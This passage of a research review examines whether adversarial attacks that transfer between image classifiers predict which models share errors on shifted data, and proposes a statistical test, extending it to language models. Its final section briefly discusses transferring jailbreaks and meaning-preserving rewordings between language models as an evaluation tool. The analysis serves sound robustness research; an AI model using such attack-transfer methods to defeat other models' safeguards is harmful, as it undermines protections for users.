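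Still, transfer identified redundancy better than simpler methods did. When Hwang and colleagues instead grouped the models by their 13 design features, two models from the same group gained 7.60%, and five gained 14.37%, which was more than five random models did. So the lower gain within clusters based on transfer does not just reflect shared components. Clusters based on a different comparison of decision boundaries gave 7.54% for two models. In a smaller test with eight models, the transfer-based score also had the strongest relation with the gain, while the boundary gap that Tramèr and colleagues proposed had little or none.

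### How far the gain reflects shared errors

The gain from averaging is an indirect measure of error overlap. To see how the two are related, suppose that two models each have an error rate $e$ and are both wrong on a share $j$ of images. Then one model is right and the other wrong on a share $2(e-j)$. Let $s$ be the fraction of those images on which the average ends up with the correct label. If the average is always wrong when both models are wrong, and always right when both are right, its error rate is $j + 2(e-j)(1-s)$. The gain is then

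$$g = \left(1 - \frac{j}{e}\right)(2s - 1)$$

The first factor is the share of one model's errors that the other does not repeat. The second depends on confidence. If each model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, the average will usually follow the correct model on images that only one of them classifies correctly. If the average is right on only half of these images ($s = 0.5$), averaging gives no gain, however little the errors overlap.

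The gain from averaging two models' predictions can vary widely even when the overlap in their errors is the same. The average pair in Mania and colleagues' set of ImageNet models had a κ of about 0.6. At an error rate of 19%, that means the second model repeats about 68% of the first one's errors. A gain of 7.78% then implies that averaging their predictions gives the right label 62% of the time when only one model is right. If it did so 57% of the time, the gain would be 4.5%, and at 67% it would be 11%.

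Differences in confidence could therefore hide a stronger relation between transfer and joint errors than the correlation of −0.32 suggests. They could also create part of that correlation, if models whose attacks transfer well also tend to be confident on the same wrong images. If the 62% applies to every pair, the difference between 7.13% and 7.84% means two models from the same cluster repeat about 70% of each other's errors, and two from different clusters about 67%. A buyer who used transfer to avoid a redundant checker would catch about three percentage points more of the errors.

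Hwang and colleagues also counted the images that every model in an ensemble got wrong. For an ensemble of two, this is the joint error count. They report that the count fell when the models came from more clusters, but not by how much. This is the closest the study comes to a direct answer, and it agrees with the results for the gain.

The 2,346 pairs make the correlation look more certain than it is, because each of the 69 models appears in 68 pairs and the pairs are therefore not independent. A model that is unusually easy to fool has higher transfer scores with all 68 partners. If it also adds little to any ensemble for an unrelated reason, it contributes to a negative correlation even though it has nothing special in common with any partner. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from −0.36 to −0.28 if all the pairs were independent, and from −0.52 to −0.09 if they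 carried only as much information as 69 independent observations. Resampling whole models rather than pairs would give a better estimate of the interval.

None of these images come from a natural shift. The closest test used Flowers-102, a set of photographs of 102 kinds of flower. Hwang and colleagues retrained all 69 models on it and kept the 16 that were at least 95% accurate, which makes 120 pairs. They compared the gain on flowers with the similarity score measured earlier on ImageNet, and report a strong relation. This is encouraging because the score came from a different task and different images. But the models had trained on photographs from Flowers-102, so the flowers were not an unfamiliar input. At that accuracy, each model also made few mistakes, which leaves little data for measuring how much their errors overlap.

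In the caption to the flower result, Hwang and colleagues describe the correlation between the score and the gain as positive, but on ImageNet it was negative. They may have reversed one of the scales. If they did not, the flower result contradicts the main one.

An appendix also reports that pairs with a higher score produced the "same misclassification" more often. This counts errors that the attack caused. It shows that models which are vulnerable to each other's attacks often give the same wrong label under attack, but not whether they make the same errors on ordinary photographs.

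### Same and different wrong labels

Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, studied those wrong labels in detail. They took adversarial examples that fooled a source model and recorded whether the target model was right, made the "same mistake" as the source, or made a "different mistake" (another wrong label). They used three image sets with ten classes each and tested 2,000 images that all of their models classified correctly, so this study also excludes natural errors.

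In most successful transfers, the two models made the same mistake. If the fooled models had chosen at random among the nine wrong classes, this would have happened in only 11% of transfers. Pairs with a higher transfer rate also had a higher rate of same mistakes, with a correlation above 0.99 in every comparison. The fraction of transfers that were same mistakes is more informative than this correlation, which would be 1 if that fraction were the same for every pair, even at 11%. Each correlation in the CIFAR-10 comparisons also rests on only seven target models.

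Even very similar models sometimes made different mistakes on the same adversarial image. Waseda and colleagues trained two networks on STL-10, an image dataset with ten object classes, using the same architecture and initial weights, so the networks differed only through randomness in training. A one-step targeted attack on one network still led the other to a different wrong label about 20% of the time. Larger changes to the image made the networks share the same mistake more often but did not make different mistakes less common.

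Ten unrelated classes are an easy test because, with so few wrong labels, two models can more easily make the same mistake by chance. The supplement to *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* adds a harder test with photographs of 100 aircraft variants, where random choice would produce the same mistake only about 1% of the time. Untargeted attacks still caused the same mistake at a high rate, but targeted attacks did so less often. When a targeted attack made on a ResNet-18 fooled a VGG-16, the two models gave the same label in 6.0% to 9.8% of cases, depending on the method. When untargeted attacks caused different mistakes, the two wrong labels tended to be aircraft from the same manufacturer.

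The last result has two possible explanations. Waseda and colleagues suggest that an attack adds a fragile pattern characteristic of one aircraft, which the second model classifies as a similar aircraft. But aircraft from one manufacturer look alike, so a model that misclassifies a Boeing will probably label it as another Boeing, whatever caused the error. The share of identical mistakes is therefore evidence of a common weakness only to the extent that it exceeds what the similarity of the classes would produce.

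To show that different mistakes can also come from real patterns in the data, Waseda and colleagues adapted the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. They altered each image so that two models gave it different chosen labels, then trained new networks on the altered images with either the first model's labels or the second's. With two ResNet-18 networks as the targets on CIFAR-10, a new ResNet-18 reached 50.1% accuracy on normal photographs with the first set of labels and 59.2% with the second. One image can therefore contain predictive patterns for two classes, and each model responds more to one of them. But with two of the label sets made for VGG-16 networks, a new ResNet-18 did little better than guessing, while a new VGG-16 scored over 70%.

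The supplement also gives a mathematical example of how two accurate models can respond differently to an attack. Each input has 1,000 weakly informative measurements. Model A gives more weight to the later measurements, and model B's weights are the mirror image of A's. Both models are right more than 99% of the time. If an attacker reverses the first 500 measurements, A is still right more than 90% of the time, but B is right less than 10% of the time.

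In the same example, with the smallest signal strength for which the accuracy claim holds, each model is wrong on about 0.13% of ordinary inputs. The cosine between the models' weights is 0.5, so each model repeats about 6% of the other's errors. That is more than 40 times the rate expected by chance, even though the attack transfers badly. If a new camera scrambled the first 500 measurements, B would fail on most inputs and A on few, so the poor transfer would have correctly predicted that their errors differ. Under a shift that affected all the measurements equally, the poor transfer would not have revealed the errors the models share.

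### Similarity inside the networks

If similarity between two networks' internal activations predicted transfer, a tester could compare the networks without running attacks. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on 20 convolutional networks with 14 kinds of attack. They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether images that produce similar activations in a layer of one network also do so in a layer of the other. They also designed a variant that compares only layers at roughly corresponding depths.

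Neither measure was consistently related to transfer. Some correlations appeared for small networks such as AlexNet and for the DenseNet family, but none for the ResNet and RegNet families, and no attack gave a consistent correlation across all the networks. The average CKA scores for pairs ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, which left little variation to correlate with transfer.

Klause and Bunzel then trained a decision tree, which predicts through a series of yes-or-no tests, to estimate the transfer rate from the similarity score. For targeted black-box attacks, which do not use the network's internals, 96% of the tree's predictions were within one percentage point of the true rate. For white-box attacks, which do use them, about 3% were that close, and the tree did worse overall than always guessing the average rate.

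The successful predictions are weak evidence that similarity matters. The tree also received the number of layers in each network, which is often enough to identify the network. Klause and Bunzel held out a random fifth of the data for testing, so the tree was trained on most of the other results for the same networks and could learn how easy each one is to fool. Attacks made on other networks succeeded 87% of the time on one large RegNet and 68% of the time on SqueezeNet, a small network. A fairer test would hold out whole networks.

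Klause and Bunzel's transfer rates also look unusual. Eight of their 14 attacks fooled other networks at least 92% of the time, although attacks fooled the network they were made for only 87% of the time on average. These eight include the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool, which both search for the smallest change that fools a model. Waseda and colleagues found that these two attacks hardly transferred, because a change just large enough for one model is usually too small for the next. The two teams must have run the attacks or counted successes very differently, and Klause and Bunzel's study cannot establish which measures predict transfer in general.

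The gap between decision boundaries does much better. Waseda and colleagues found that it correlated with the rate of same mistakes at −0.90 or more strongly. But they measured the gap in the direction of an attack on the source model, so it is almost a restatement of transfer. The correlation confirms Tramèr and colleagues' geometric account but gives testers no independent way to predict which models share weaknesses.

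### Training that reduces transfer

All of these studies compare models that happen to differ. A stronger test would deliberately reduce the transfer between two models and check whether their natural errors also overlap less. If shared fragile features cause both transfer and shared errors, removing those features should lower both.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, carried out the first half of this test. They trained groups of small ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 so that attacks would not carry over between them. Given photographs of a dog and a ship, for example, the method makes tiny changes to the dog photograph until one of the first network's layers responds to it almost as it does to the ship. The other networks then train on the altered photograph with the label "dog", so they learn to ignore the patterns that the first network takes as signs of a ship. Each network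 takes its turn as the source. Unlike adversarial training, the method lets each network keep some fragile features as long as the others use different ones.

Transfer fell sharply. In a group of three networks, only 3% to 6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one also fooled another when each pixel could change by at most 0.03. Two earlier methods with the same aim, ADP and GAL, did much worse. With ADP, 60% to 70% of attacks transferred, and with GAL, more than 80% transferred between two of the three networks.

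The table gives the accuracy of each group on ordinary CIFAR-10 images when the networks average their predictions.

| Networks in the group | Ordinary training | ADP | GAL | DVERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93.9% | 92.8% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 93.9% | 93.2% | 91.1% | 91.9% |
| 8 | 94.4% | 93.4% | 92.4% | 91.1% |

Ensemble accuracy was 2.0 to 3.3 percentage points lower with DVERGE than with ordinary training. If DVERGE had made the networks share fewer natural errors without making each network worse, averaging would have helped more and accuracy would have been higher. Going from three networks to eight raised accuracy by 0.5 points with ordinary training and lowered it by 0.2 points with DVERGE.

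But a group's accuracy depends on both its members' accuracy and how much their errors overlap, and for ordinary images Yang and colleagues report only the group's accuracy. The group of three was wrong 8.7% of the time. That would happen if each network were wrong on the same 8.7% of images, or if each were wrong about 18% of the time, their errors were independent and the group followed the majority. The published accuracy is compatible with almost any amount of overlap between these extremes. DVERGE also trains each network against more opponents in a larger group, which could lower its individual accuracy and explain why adding networks did not help.

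Yang and colleagues varied how strongly DVERGE altered the training images. With a mild setting, 8% to 10% of attacks transferred between its three networks, and the group was 92.9% accurate on ordinary images. The ADP group of three was 92.8% accurate, although about 60% to 70% of attacks transferred between its members. A large difference in transfer therefore came with almost no difference in accuracy. Either the natural errors overlapped about as much in both groups, or they overlapped less with DVERGE but its individual networks were less accurate, which cancelled out the benefit. The second explanation is possible because a network that must avoid the patterns its partners use has fewer useful ones left.

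The training did not always work, which offers a way to separate these explanations. In one group of five networks trained with the strongest setting, 79% of the attacks on the second network fooled the fourth, and 48% of the attacks on the fourth fooled the second, while most other pairs had become resistant to each other's attacks. If the second and fourth also missed more of the same ordinary images than the other pairs did, after a correction for each network's accuracy, that would be better evidence of a causal link than any correlation across architectures, because all five networks shared an architecture, a dataset and a training method.

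## Whether transfer adds anything to agreement on ordinary inputs, and how to test it

A tester who measures transfer between two classifiers needs labelled photographs to attack. The tester can also run both models on the unaltered photographs and compute κ, the overlap in their errors corrected for accuracy, without an attack or access to either model's internals. If pairs that share many errors on ordinary photographs also share many on shifted ones, transfer is worth measuring only if adding it to ordinary κ better predicts shared errors under shift.

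A high transfer rate may partly reflect agreement on ordinary inputs. Fawzi and colleagues proved that two classifiers that rarely disagree on ordinary data must share adversarial perturbations. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* reports a similar pattern in experiments on a Rashomon set, a collection of models that fit the data almost equally well. The experiments searched the set for the model that did best on attacks made against the original one. The stronger the attack, the less often the chosen model's predictions on ordinary inputs matched the original's. Hwang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.32 between transfer and the gain from averaging two models, but this doesn't rule out that transfer partly reflects ordinary agreement, because they measured both on ordinary images and did not hold ordinary agreement fixed.

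### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, showed that ordinary agreement often predicts agreement under shift very closely. They defined agreement as the share of inputs on which two models give the same label, right or wrong, so measuring it requires no correct answers. For many shifts, a pair's out-of-distribution agreement is almost a linear function of its in-distribution agreement:

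$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_{\text{out}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_{\text{in}}) + b$$

The probit, $\Phi^{-1}$, is the inverse of the normal distribution function $\Phi$. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% is larger on the probit scale than a rise from 50% to 51%. For the shift from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, $a$ is 0.972 and $b$ is −0.274, so two models that agree on 80% of the original test images should agree on about 71% of the new ones.

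Miller and colleagues had already shown that the same kind of line relates a single model's accuracy on ordinary and shifted data. Baek and colleagues compared the two lines using 50 networks for ImageNetV2 and at least 150 for each of the other shifts. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

| Shift | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | $R^2$, accuracy | $R^2$, agreement |
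|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial snow | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Tumour slides (Camelyon17) | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.263 | 0.226 |
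| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.738 | 0.424 |

In the first six rows, both lines fit almost perfectly and have nearly the same slope. The difference in slope is statistically distinguishable from zero only for CIFAR-10.2. In the last two rows, the new hospital and the new wildlife cameras from WILDS, neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line well, so the linear pattern fails on two of the three shifts taken from practical use. The matching slopes also seem specific to neural networks. When Baek and colleagues repeated the comparison with random forests, support vector machines and other older methods, the agreement line generally had a different slope from the accuracy line.

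A tester can use the match to estimate accuracy on shifted data without labels for that data, by fitting the line to agreement and applying it to each model's known in-distribution accuracy. The better of Baek and colleagues' two versions was off by 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points on average where the line holds, and by about 5 points on the tumour slides and wildlife cameras. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark of such methods, reports that agreement ranks models well by shifted accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.926 on ImageNet-R and 0.979 on RxRx1, a set of cell images that differ between laboratory batches.

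### Why the line does not settle the matter

These results concern raw agreement and accuracy. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so a line can appear even if every pair has the same excess overlap in errors. Suppose, for example, that every pair has a κ of 0.6 on both test sets and gives the same wrong label on half of the images that both models miss. Suppose also that the two models in a pair are equally accurate and that their accuracy falls as Baek and colleagues' line for ImageNetV2 predicts.

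| Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, shifted | Agreement, ordinary | Agreement, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 47% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| 75% | 63% | 76.3% | 67.4% |
| 85% | 75% | 84.9% | 76.2% |

On the probit scale, a straight line through the top and bottom rows passes within half a percentage point of the middle row. Agreement follows a line even though κ does not differ between pairs, so there is no variation in κ to predict.

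In the example, the agreement line has a slope of 0.78, well below the accuracy line's 0.95, whereas the two slopes Baek and colleagues observed nearly matched. Their match therefore implies that, on average, weak models agree less on shifted images than they would if κ were constant. It does not show whether, among pairs of equally accurate models, those with the highest κ on ordinary images still have the highest κ on shifted ones. Testing that requires computing κ for the same pairs on both test sets and correlating the two.

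Agreement has another advantage, because a tester can measure it on the new inputs themselves as soon as some arrive, even without labels. With only two possible labels, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. If $a$ is now the agreement on the new inputs and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two accuracies, the joint error rate is exactly

$$j = \frac{1 + a - p_A - p_B}{2}$$

Suppose two tumour detectors agree on 80% of slides from a new scanner and the tester estimates that each is 75% accurate. Both are then wrong on 15% of slides, compared with 6% if their errors were independent. This result is sensitive to errors in the accuracy estimate. If each detector is really 5.5 points less accurate, the average size of Baek and colleagues' estimation error on tumour slides, both are wrong on 20.5% of slides. With more than two labels, this calculation gives only the minimum joint error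 rate, and the true rate can be up to twice as high.

Transfer therefore has a clear practical advantage only before any inputs from the new conditions exist, for example before the scanner is installed. Even then, it is useful only if it improves on predictions made from κ on ordinary inputs.

### Models that share a starting point

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extended the work to models pre-trained on very large general datasets and then briefly fine-tuned for one task. The paper repeatedly fine-tuned a single pre-trained model, such as the image model CLIP or the language model GPT-2, varying one source of randomness at a time. When the runs differed in the random initialization of the final layer, the agreement and accuracy lines matched. When they differed only in the order or subset of the training data, agreement on shifted inputs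 stayed close to agreement on ordinary inputs, even though accuracy fell.

This second pattern implies shared errors. Suppose two such models are each 90% accurate on ordinary inputs and 70% accurate on shifted ones, and give the same answer on 95% of each. On the shifted inputs, they can both be right at most 70% of the time, so they must give the same wrong answer at least 25% of the time. Each model therefore repeats at least five sixths of the other's errors. These numbers are invented, but the inference holds whenever accuracy falls much further than agreement. Testers can suspect this redundancy without running an attack if they know that the models share a base model and started training with the same final layer.

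Pairs built on different language models behaved more like independently trained networks. The paper's eleven models came from the OPT, GPT and Llama families and were adjusted for text classification and for answering questions about a passage. They all followed one accuracy line, and so did the agreement between models from different families. But for unadjusted checkpoints of the language model OLMo-7B, saved at different points in its training, performance and agreement on ordinary inputs each only weakly predicted its own value under shift. Agreement was again a poor guide on Camelyon17 ($R^2$ of 0.59) and iWildCam (0.85).

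### Partial correlation

A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities go together after removing what a third quantity explains in each. Here $x$ is the transfer rate of a pair of models, $y$ is its κ on shifted inputs, and $z$ is its κ on ordinary inputs. With $r$ for an ordinary correlation,

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

In an invented study, transfer correlates at 0.5 with shifted κ and at 0.6 with ordinary κ, and the two κ values correlate at 0.8. If transfer were related to shifted κ only through ordinary κ, it would still correlate with shifted κ at 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The partial correlation controlling for ordinary κ is 0.02 / 0.48, or about 0.04, so the transfer rate adds almost nothing, although the 0.5 would look like a success if reported alone. The next table keeps the 0.6 and the 0.8 and varies only the correlation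 between transfer and shifted κ.

| Correlation of transfer with shifted κ | Partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.46 |

A study that reports only the raw correlation between transfer and shared errors cannot show whether transfer adds anything to agreement on ordinary inputs, because small differences in that correlation lead to very different conclusions.

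Measurement error in ordinary κ can make transfer seem to add information when it adds none. Suppose transfer's correlation with shifted κ is exactly the 0.48 expected from ordinary κ alone, but noise accounts for a fifth of the variation in measured ordinary κ. Controlling for the measured value then removes too little, and the partial correlation is 0.16 instead of 0. A test needs either enough images to keep this error small or a correction for sampling noise. For two models with 75% accuracy and a κ of 0.6, about 10,000 images bring the standard error of κ down to about 0.01. That is precise enough if κ differs between pairs by 0.05, but not if it differs by only 0.02.

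### A comparable study of language models

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, September 2026) is the closest existing template for such a test. It tested whether an easily computed measure of difference between two models' writing predicts how often the models fail together on unrelated questions. The study used neither adversarial attacks nor a defined natural shift, but it measured the predictor on one set of inputs and shared errors on another, and it controlled for simpler explanations. A test of transfer needs the same structure.

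They collected 50 answers from each of 38 language models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They then compared answers from two models by normalised compression distance. If $C(x)$ is the length of text $x$ after a compression program has shortened it, and $xy$ is the two texts joined together,

$$\mathrm{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}$$

If two answers compress to 500 and 600 bytes separately and to 900 bytes together, the distance is (900 − 500)/600, or 0.67. The more patterns the texts share, the less extra space the second one needs. Because the distance also depends on how often each character occurs, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every answer, measured the distance again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled distance did not predict.

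They measured shared failure on ten benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. Each model answered every question five times, so a pair of models gives up to 25 combinations of answers per question. Their measure, correlated wrong-answer agreement (CWA), is the share of combinations with at least one wrong answer in which both models gave the same wrong answer. It therefore combines how often both models are wrong with how often they choose the same wrong answer.

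They then corrected CWA for chance. If models A and B are wrong with probabilities $e_A$ and $e_B$, the agreement $E$ expected by chance and the corrected score are

$$E = \bar h \cdot \frac{e_A e_B}{1 - (1-e_A)(1-e_B)}, \qquad \kappa_{\text{CWA}} = \frac{\mathrm{CWA} - E}{1 - E}$$

The first fraction is the chance that both models are wrong given that at least one is, assuming their errors are independent. The factor $\bar h$ is how often two wrong answers to the same question match, estimated from the other 36 models. It keeps a tempting wrong option from making a pair look similar. For example, if one model is wrong 30% of the time, the other 40%, and other models' wrong answers match half the time, the expected value is 0.12/0.58 × 0.5 = 0.10. An observed value of 0.25 then gives a corrected score of 0.16. The correction doesn't fully account for difficulty, because the first fraction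 assumes that errors fall independently across questions, so hard questions still raise the score for all pairs.

Across the 703 pairs, greater distance went with less shared failure. The partial rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), controlling for the pair's average accuracy, the gap between the two accuracies, and the similarity in meaning of the two models' answers. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the effect is small, corresponding to about 5% of the variation in rank. The average corrected score fell from 0.167 for the pairs with the least distance to 0.086 for those with the most.

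The result depended heavily on the choice of measures and controls. The correlation was −0.148 without the control for meaning and −0.037 with the accuracy gap as the only control. Before Tieman and Markou removed the effect of character frequencies, the correlation with compression distance was positive (+0.101), so more distant pairs shared slightly more failures. They give reasons for each choice, but a test of transfer should fix its measures and controls before anyone computes the correlation.

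### Why 703 pairs are not 703 observations

As with Hwang and colleagues' image classifiers, the pairs are not independent, because each of the 38 models appears in 37 of them. Tieman and Markou represent a pair's value as an overall mean plus a contribution from each model plus a remainder specific to the pair. If the model contributions have variance $\sigma_a^2$ and the remainders $\sigma_e^2$, the average over all pairs of $M$ models has variance

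$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar x) = \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{M(M-1)} + \frac{4\sigma_a^2}{M}$$

The first term shrinks as the number of pairs grows, but the second shrinks only as the number of models grows. In their data, the models' own contributions accounted for 61% to 85% of the variation in shared failure. If that share were 70% in a test with 30 models, the average over the 435 pairs would be only as precise as an average over about 21 independent pairs.

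Tieman and Markou calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole models. They drew 38 models at random with replacement, formed all pairs except those matching a model with itself, and recalculated the partial correlation. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To check the method, they simulated 300 datasets with no true association. The interval wrongly excluded zero in 3% of them, close to the intended 5%.

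A simpler method leaves out one model at a time. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) used this for the 153 pairs among 18 models, recalculating each summary 18 times and leaving out a different model and its 17 pairs each time. On Tieman and Markou's data, the two methods gave intervals of nearly the same width.

Even with 38 models, the interval excluded zero on only four of the ten benchmarks. A study of transfer with 30 models and a single shift could therefore easily miss an effect as large as Tieman and Markou's.

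### A test for image classifiers

*Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (2022) came close to the missing test. It used an image generator to make pictures that ResNets or vision transformers misclassified, then measured how often these failures transferred to a large set of other ImageNet models and computed κ between the models on the same pictures. But generated pictures are neither tiny perturbations nor natural photographs, and both measurements came from one set of images, so the study cannot show whether either predicts the other on new data.

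A direct test could use about 30 ImageNet classifiers of similar accuracy, or 435 pairs. Similar accuracy keeps the ceiling on κ high and limits the errors that pairs share by chance. The models still have to differ enough for κ to vary, and training data may matter most for this. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found a lower κ between two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a version of it with altered textures, than between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 trained on the same images. The set should therefore include models trained on several kinds of data and a few near-copies that differ only in their random seeds. Near-copies will have high transfer and high κ on every test set, and a handful of them could produce most of a correlation, so the analysis should also be run without them.

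For each pair, the tester then measures transfer in both directions. The protocols in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* remove several ways a transfer rate can mislead. They limit untargeted attacks to 4/255 per pixel but allow targeted attacks up to 16/255, since almost no targeted attacks succeed at 4/255. They count only images that every model classified correctly before the attack. They also divide the transfer rate by the success rate of direct attacks on the target. If attacks made on A fool both B and C 30% of the time, while direct attacks fool B 60% of the time and C 90%, the normalised rates are 0.50 for B and 0.33 for C. C's errors then look more like general fragility than B's do.

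The test should use several attacks, scaled in different ways, and a result should count only if it holds for all of them, because no single way of scaling is reliable. *FlyHack* (2026) compared 50 models of the fruit fly's visual system with six ordinary convolutional networks. When it scaled each attack to the source model's weakness, attacks transferred less often between the fly models (0.15) than between convolutional networks of the same size (0.29). With a fixed limit on attack size, they transferred more often between the fly models (0.61) than between the convolutional networks (0.50). The rates for convolutional networks come from only six ordered pairs, but the reversal shows that the choice of scaling can change which models appear more alike.

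The outcome is κ on several natural shifts. ImageNet models can be tested on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R without retraining. ObjectNet covers only some of ImageNet's classes, so κ on ordinary images should be computed on the same classes for comparison. Camelyon17 and iWildCam each need their own group of trained models, but they are more informative because κ on ordinary images predicts little there, which leaves room for transfer to improve the prediction. ImageNetV2 closely resembles the original test set, so κ on ordinary images may predict κ under that shift so well that transfer can add almost nothing.

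The test needs four controls. Two are the average accuracy of the pair and the gap between its accuracies, measured on the shifted images, since models of equal ordinary accuracy can fall by different amounts. A third is κ on ordinary images. The last is item difficulty. To remove its effect, the tester can sort the images into bands by how many of the other 28 models miss them, and compute the expected agreement within each band:

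$$c_{\text{exp}}^{*} = \sum_b w_b\left[p_{A,b}\,p_{B,b} + (1-p_{A,b})(1-p_{B,b})\right]$$

Here $w_b$ is the share of images in band $b$, and $p_{A,b}$ and $p_{B,b}$ are the two models' accuracies there. Replacing $c_{\text{exp}}$ with $c_{\text{exp}}^{*}$ in the formula for κ gives a measure of excess overlap among equally hard images. In the earlier example, where a fifth of the images were hard, two models with nothing special in common had a κ of 0.56, while the adjusted κ would be about 0.

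Subtracting each model's average effect from both transfer and κ separates the similarity specific to a pair from the general fragility of its members. This matters because the claim is about shared weaknesses, and fragile models may also make unusual errors for other reasons.

The easiest version of the test would start with the 69 similarly accurate classifiers of Hwang and colleagues, who already have a transfer score for every pair. The remaining work would be to run the classifiers on the shifted photographs, record which images each one misses, and compute κ. This requires no new attacks, though a full test would add the stricter protocols later.

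### What each view predicts

If shared fragile cues cause both kinds of failure, the partial correlation should be positive. A cue that works on ordinary photographs causes few errors there, so two models can share it without a high ordinary κ. An attack would reveal the shared cue before the shift does. Transfer should therefore add most where a shift disturbs fine detail, as a new scanner can, and on iWildCam and Camelyon17, where ordinary agreement predicts poorly. The two models should also give the same wrong label on shifted images more often than similarity between classes would explain.

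If adversarial transfer and correlated errors under shift are separate properties, transfer may still correlate positively with κ on shifted inputs, because accurate, similar models tend to have both. The partial correlation should be close to zero after controlling for κ on ordinary inputs, accuracy and difficulty.

| Result | Shared cues | Separate properties |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer and shifted κ, no controls | Positive | Positive or near zero |
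| After all four controls | Positive | Near zero |
| After also removing each model's average | Still positive | Near zero |
| Shifts where the agreement line fails | Strongest | No stronger than elsewhere |

If the interval for the partial correlation excluded even a modest value, such as 0.1, on every shift, that would be strong evidence against the view that transfer adds information beyond ordinary agreement. A positive partial correlation on most shifts, under every attack and after removing the model averages, would be evidence against the view that it adds nothing. A positive result on ImageNetV2 alone would be weak evidence, since noise in the measured ordinary κ could produce it there.

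A null result is informative only if κ differs between model pairs by more than noise. The tester can check this by splitting the shifted images into random halves and computing κ for every pair on each half. If the two sets of values barely correlate, the differences between pairs are mostly noise and no predictor could do well. A test with models as similar as the ResNet-18 variants of Meding and colleagues, whose κ hardly varied, would probably fail this check.

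The controls can also hide a causal effect. If shared cues cause errors on both ordinary and shifted images, ordinary κ already contains part of their effect, and controlling for it removes that part. The partial correlation could then be zero even though shared cues cause shared errors. A zero would still mean that a buyer who already knows ordinary κ gains nothing from measuring transfer. To test the causal claim, researchers would have to change transfer deliberately, for example with the training method of Yang and colleagues, and see whether κ on shifted images changes for networks of equal individual accuracy.

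A correlation also doesn't measure how many errors a buyer would avoid. The study could estimate this by choosing a partner for each model once by lowest transfer and once by lowest ordinary κ, then counting the errors that each partner fails to catch on shifted images. The researchers should set any cut-offs on one group of models and make the comparison on another, so that they don't reward a method that merely recognises models it has seen.

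### Changes for language models

The design hardly changes for text classifiers fine-tuned for one task. Ordinary and shifted data are easy to define, for example as two different collections of sentence pairs, and the agreement line holds across different base models. The design needs more changes for general-purpose language models.

The attack has to test the same kind of behavior as the errors it is meant to predict. Jailbreaks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and companies train refusals separately from knowledge. Two models could share a jailbreak because they had similar refusal training and still make different factual mistakes. A closer analogue of the image test would reword a question without changing its meaning until one model answers wrongly, then give the same wording to another model. The study should measure both kinds of transfer, because people compare models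 using jailbreaks more often than reworded questions.

Corrected CWA is a better outcome measure than κ because it separates models that give the same wrong answer from models that are both wrong but give different answers. Repeated sampling also matters, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. On multiple-choice questions, the order of the options should change between samples. Otherwise, a shared preference for one letter will look like a shared mistake, as Ali found.

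Shifted questions, such as those about events after the training cutoff, need a comparison set of ordinary questions in the same format, for example questions about earlier events. The models may have seen old benchmark questions during training. If so, they would make fewer errors on the ordinary set, and the overlap in those errors would be a less reliable control.

The test should also control for company, architecture and accuracy, since Kim and colleagues found that such characteristics explained between 34% and 62% of the variation in how alike two models' errors were. A transfer rate that only indicates which company made a model would add nothing for buyers, who already know the company. Tieman and Markou's compression distance is another control to include, since it requires only the models' answers to ordinary prompts. Gradient-based jailbreaks require access to a model's internals,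 so testers could measure transfer to many commercial models but not from them.

Related models also make the data less independent than they look. Two versions of one model may differ only slightly, but resampling individual models would still treat them as separate evidence. The study should also leave out each company's models in turn and check whether the partial correlation remains.
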